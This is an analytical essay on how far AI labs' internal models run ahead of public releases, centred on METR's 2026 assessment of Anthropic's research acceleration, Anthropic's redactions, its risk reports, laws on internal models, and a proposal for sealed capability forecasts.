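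Informal guesses often put internal models about six months ahead of public ones. GPT-4's delay fits this, as does Mythos Preview, which was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. But Anthropic released a public model at the level of Mythos Preview three and a half months after its staff first used Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released one after only about two months. Model 2 was only about a month ahead on the AECI. Some critics of the guess point out that an internal model may be months ahead on one skill, as the olympiad model was, without being better in general. Six months is a reasonable upper estimate for the general capability gap in the documented cases of 2026, but too high as an average. None of these figures includes the uncombined gain.

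### Why the lead may stay small

Competition makes an unreleased model lose value quickly. According to Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models in succession set a new public ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every 53 days. A company that held back a record-setting model for six months could expect about three newer records before release. If the outside estimate is right, GPT-5.5 Pro would have overtaken Mythos Preview on the public scale within weeks.

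Companies also need revenue to pay for chips. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81x in the first quarter of 2026, probably faster than any company of its size had ever grown. With demand rising that quickly, delaying a better product by even a month could lose a company a lot of revenue. A company may also lose customers if its public models are only as good as its competitors', however good its internal models are.

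These incentives are weaker for models that were never going to be products. Anthropic can earn revenue from a later model that uses what it learned from an exploratory one such as Model 2, so it gives up little by not releasing the exploratory model.

### Why it may grow

Safety testing has already delayed releases. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. More capable models will probably need more testing, but the delay need not keep growing if companies develop safeguards faster than new risks emerge. Fable 5's safeguards made it possible to release a model of this strength to the public, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, a few weeks after its warning.

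A shortage of computing power could have a more lasting effect. Todd reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of typically falling by 30% a year. He doubts that Anthropic can maintain its revenue growth, partly because there is not enough compute. A company may have enough chips to train a very large model and offer it to a few thousand employees, but not to millions of customers. It would then release a smaller model and keep the larger one.

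Internal use gives companies another reason to delay releasing a model. Chips that serve customers can't be used for research, and a model that helps staff build its successor may be worth more inside the company than on the market. Releasing it would also help competitors' researchers. So far there is little evidence that internal use has greatly accelerated research. In its assessment of Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model's ability to accelerate internal research was "in line with current trends".

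If internal use of unreleased models sped up research, the public trend might not show it, because the company would be keeping those models to itself. For example, if internal progress rose from 14 to 20 ECI points a year while the release delay grew by 3.6 months a year, the formula above implies that released models would still improve by 14 points a year.

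## What inside access and disclosure rules reveal

Anthropic let staff from METR, an outside organisation, work at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether its research was speeding up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

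### METR's access to Anthropic

METR asked for much the same records that a company would need to forecast its next model, and got most of them. According to thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length, METR saw:

- benchmark and AECI scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that AI agents had spent on them;
- the history of algorithmic efficiency and model strength in both pretraining and RL, and of improvements in the use of data and chips;
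- figures for training compute in each area;
- headcount, and which staff members had contributed which advances;
- staff surveys, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The two sides agreed on the topics in advance and left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR and commenting on drafts. METR believes nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring acceleration, so their help was valuable, but it also gave Anthropic some influence over how METR interpreted the evidence.

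Anthropic also gave METR forecasts of a future model's metrics. Such forecasts have to include an estimate of how much the company's still-separate advances will contribute. The timing would in principle have let METR compare a forecast with the finished model, since Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August to September and Model 4 in September to October. METR's published findings include neither the forecasts nor a record of how accurate earlier ones had been.

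### Twice the former pace

METR's main published evidence is the AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated its long-term rate at 13.6 AECI points a year. If METR's baseline was similar, the new rate is about 26 points a year (20 to 38). At that rate, a two-month release delay corresponds to about 4.3 points of progress instead of 2.3.

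METR's overall judgement is less exact, and it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This wider range is METR's opinion about capability on well-specified tasks, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of the team disagreed with one another. Press accounts have confused it with the narrower range, which is a statistical result about benchmark scores. thezvi labels the wider range a confidence interval, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) correctly gives both.

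METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Continued growth in compute may still account for much of Anthropic's progress, but that growth did not speed up. This makes an unusually large training run a less likely explanation for the year as a whole, although one could still explain much of the jump to Mythos Preview.

If compute did not accelerate, everything else must have accelerated more than the total did. Suppose that compute and better methods each supplied half of the former growth. If the total rises from 1 to 1.9 and compute still supplies 0.5, methods have to supply 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before. A company whose methods previously made training four times as efficient each year would have built up an uncombined gain of 2x in six months, worth about 3.6 ECI points. At 2.8 times that rate on a logarithmic scale, the gain would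 be 7x, worth about 10 points.

The equal split is invented, and some gains from RL have no compute multiplier. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on the split. If METR is right about compute, the part of Anthropic's lead that exists only as tested methods has probably grown faster than its benchmark scores.

### What the unreleased models add to the trend

Before METR's report, the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model estimated the acceleration at 1.7x. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who relied on the earlier figure would have somewhat underestimated the acceleration.

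But the difference is small. On a base of 13.6 points a year, going from 1.7x to 1.9x adds 2.7 points over a year, which Anthropic would gain in five or six weeks at the new pace. The 1.7x figure also lies well inside METR's interval. Because 1.7x is already a large acceleration, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, goes too far in concluding that the acceleration is visible only if the internal models are included.

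The unreleased models are more useful for deciding what kind of acceleration took place. thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend. A lasting increase to 1.9x the old rate, starting in October 2025, would have put a model about 5 points above the trend by late February, when staff first used Mythos Preview, so nobody could have distinguished a single jump from a lasting increase at that time.

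By October 2026, the best model would still be 5.8 points above the old line after a single jump, but about 12 points above it after a year at 1.9x. Models 3 and 4 finished training late enough to distinguish the two possibilities, and thezvi thinks that METR's graph, which includes the internal models, rules out the single jump. "Rules out" may be too strong, because there are only a few new data points and each score is uncertain by several points, but a lasting acceleration now fits better.

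Neither figure measures the internal lead, because a company that released every model immediately could have the same acceleration and no lead. Part of the gap between 1.7x and 1.9x may also come from having later data. If Anthropic had released Models 3 and 4 as soon as they were ready, outsiders would have had the same scores that METR had.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR believes AI now causes most of the acceleration. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

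The 80% is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If AI supplied 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times its former pace without that contribution. Its pace with AI is about 1.6 times that. AI's full effect on today's pace could be larger, because Anthropic's researchers already had some AI help during the baseline years.

Outside expectations had been much lower. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to thezvi. METR had not expected a large acceleration either, because ideas become harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute, so a company would have to expand its other inputs enormously to double its pace. METR changed its mind after seeing the internal data, which makes its conclusion more credible because the team was not looking to confirm an existing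 belief.

Staff reported a far larger effect in informal polls on the company's Slack, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up a researcher does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

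A simple model illustrates the second reason. Suppose research consists of staff work and waiting for experiments to run, and AI speeds up only the staff work. If staff work used to take 55% of the time, making it 12 times as fast would double the overall pace. Making it only 6 times as fast would raise the overall pace to 1.8 times the original. The polls and the AECI are therefore compatible, but an outsider can infer very little about the company's pace from a doubling in self-reported productivity.

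METR had objected to this kind of evidence before, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown that people estimate such effects badly. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research considerably before automating all of it, which by METR's account is roughly what has happened since. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

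### Reasons the estimate may be too high or too low

METR gives three reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. Causes other than AI may have contributed more to Anthropic's research than METR allowed for. The AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on less well-defined work may have been slower. This is close to Naam's objection to benchmarks. Finally, Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

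The first reason affects only how much of the speed-up METR attributes to AI, while the other two affect the 1.9x itself. If Anthropic's baseline rate had been 16 points a year instead of 13.6, the same recent growth would be an acceleration of only 1.6x. A low baseline would also fit Todd's suggestion that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up.

METR's reasons for a possible underestimate mostly concern the near future. Some growth rates appeared to have risen further in recent months, and progress may accelerate again as AI takes over more research tasks. METR also found signs that the AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

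METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, which is a much weaker claim than that no bottleneck exists. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so readers cannot check how METR reached its finding.

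Two weeks later, METR published its evidence from models that anyone can use. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The AECI has the same measurement problem, since most of its benchmarks were already too easy for Mythos Preview.

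### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found especially informative, including the detailed description of the data METR saw and some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they cover.

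METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful reader might have reached a different conclusion. It also says that outsiders have to trust its judgement more than is ideal on such an important question. The 1.9x figure is easier to assess because METR published the AECI analysis behind it. The claims about compute, the role of AI and the absence of bottlenecks depend much more on records that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

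Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He said Anthropic was still assessing this trade-off. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its safety rules.

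His argument is strong for methods. If Anthropic has found a much better way to do RL, publishing it would help its competitors. The argument is weaker for summary figures such as the difference between a predicted and an actual loss, which reveals almost nothing about the training recipe. But a sufficiently detailed summary can still help a competitor, who would know where to look if they learned that most of the gain came from RL.

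Critics have also pointed out that information can be shared without being published. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of access, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Legislators could then read the evidence without handing it to other developers, and METR would not be the only outside reader.

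Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors may welcome evidence of rapid progress, but the same evidence could bring the company closer to its own safety thresholds. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free use of models from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also depends on those companies' goodwill for any future investigation of this kind.

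### The public and private risk reports

METR's second publication of 5 November offers a rare comparison between what a company tells the public and what it knows. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, along with other internal data. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of that research. According to KSL, METR found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

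The statement in the August report and the estimate of 1.9x do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic compared its pace in August with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR's 1.9x compares the company's pace with its own past pace and includes causes other than AI. By the calculation above, METR's central figures imply that AI has made recent progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is still below two. METR's estimate also describes October, when Anthropic had newer models.

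The distinction matters for the two-years-in-one threshold in Anthropic's safety rules. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the team, went further. Based on the assessment and the rules, she thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her view is easy to defend if doubling the pace is enough. If only the acceleration caused by AI counts, METR's central estimate is somewhat less than a doubling, though a doubling is well within its range of uncertainty.

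Anthropic's own published estimates rose within a few weeks. thezvi notes that the document accompanying Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The Haiku 5.5 figure of 1.7x followed, and then METR's 1.9x. The rise may partly reflect real acceleration and partly more data, but someone who had read nothing after the August report would have thought the company was moving noticeably more slowly.

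### Evaluators inside the company

A longer-lasting arrangement began in October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish independent assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact some information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

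These terms are better for the public than those of the acceleration assessment, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. McCandlish describes the two as separate projects, and the new arrangement as part of the company's commitment to pacing the frontier. The arrangement's value for forecasting depends on details the announcement doesn't specify. Staff with this access should be able to learn about a finished model long before its release. They would learn about advances that have not yet been combined only if Anthropic's risk teams do, and whether they could publish an expected gain depends on how broadly the company interprets "model architecture".

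METR's assessment of the pace of research covered only Anthropic, and nothing comparable exists for the other large developers. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks inside OpenAI's systems, but they were testing how well the company monitors its AI agents.

### Laws on unreleased models

Most safety rules developed around product releases. METR argued against this approach in January 2025, saying that a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it and that testing before release comes too late. Legislators have since dealt with part of the problem.

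California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, explicitly covers internal use of AI models. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. As enacted, the law requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

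The state could therefore learn something about a model like Model 4 before the public does, if the model is large enough. But the summaries are confidential, and because they concern catastrophic risk, a developer need not include a score or a release date. The duty does not cover advances that have not yet been combined in a model, because a risk assessment of internal use can only cover models that exist. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months after SB 53, also relies on safety frameworks and incident reports, and its duties likewise apply to models rather than to expected gains.

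The EU's AI Act can require disclosure earlier, before a model's training is complete. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notification covers compute but not how well the developer expects the model to perform.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a capability forecast. For each serious risk, companies that sign the code define tiers that rank how dangerous a model is. They must then estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their existing models have reached, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. A company can hardly make this estimate honestly without considering the advances it expects to combine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

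Even so, an estimated date for a risk tier is a coarse forecast, because a company could predict the date correctly and still be wrong about nearly every multiplier behind it. The estimates go to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders may never be able to compare them with the results. The AI Act also mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

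### Forecasts recorded before a run

Several of these gaps would narrow if companies recorded their forecasts before training and let someone check them afterwards. Marin has shown that an open laboratory can do this in public. A commercial developer could do it confidentially by giving its forecast to an evaluator such as METR, which already has the necessary access.

Before a large training run, the company would give the evaluator its planned compute, the loss it expects on a fixed held-out text set, and a range for the model's score on an index such as the AECI. It would also estimate how much of the improvement should come from newly combined methods. The evaluator would keep the forecast sealed until the run ended, then publish only the size of the error and whether the result fell inside the range, without revealing which methods the company used. The company would also have to log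 any changes to the recipe during the run, since otherwise it could adjust the recipe to reach the predicted loss.

One accurate forecast could be luck, but a record builds up quickly at a company that finishes a model every month or two, as Anthropic did between July and October. Suppose the company forecasts a range for each of ten models and gives each result an 80% chance of falling inside its range. A well-calibrated forecaster would be right about eight times. If four or fewer results fell inside their ranges, the ranges would almost certainly be too narrow, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than 1% of the time. Ten models would be much weaker evidence if the forecasts shared a large error.

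The evaluator could use the same record to estimate the uncombined gain. If a company's past forecasts had been accurate, its forecast for the next model would be credible evidence of how far its research had moved beyond its newest finished model. The evaluator could publish the estimate as a broad range in months or index points, with a delay if necessary. More sensitive figures, such as efficiency gains in pretraining and RL, could go only to auditors or a government agency.

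METR has published a list of questions about research acceleration that it believes the public needs answered to judge the risk of losing control of AI. But if reporting is voluntary, a company can stop sharing its forecasts when they become alarming or commercially valuable, which is when outsiders would most need to see them. A legal duty to record the forecasts would prevent this, even if the law let the company keep its methods secret.
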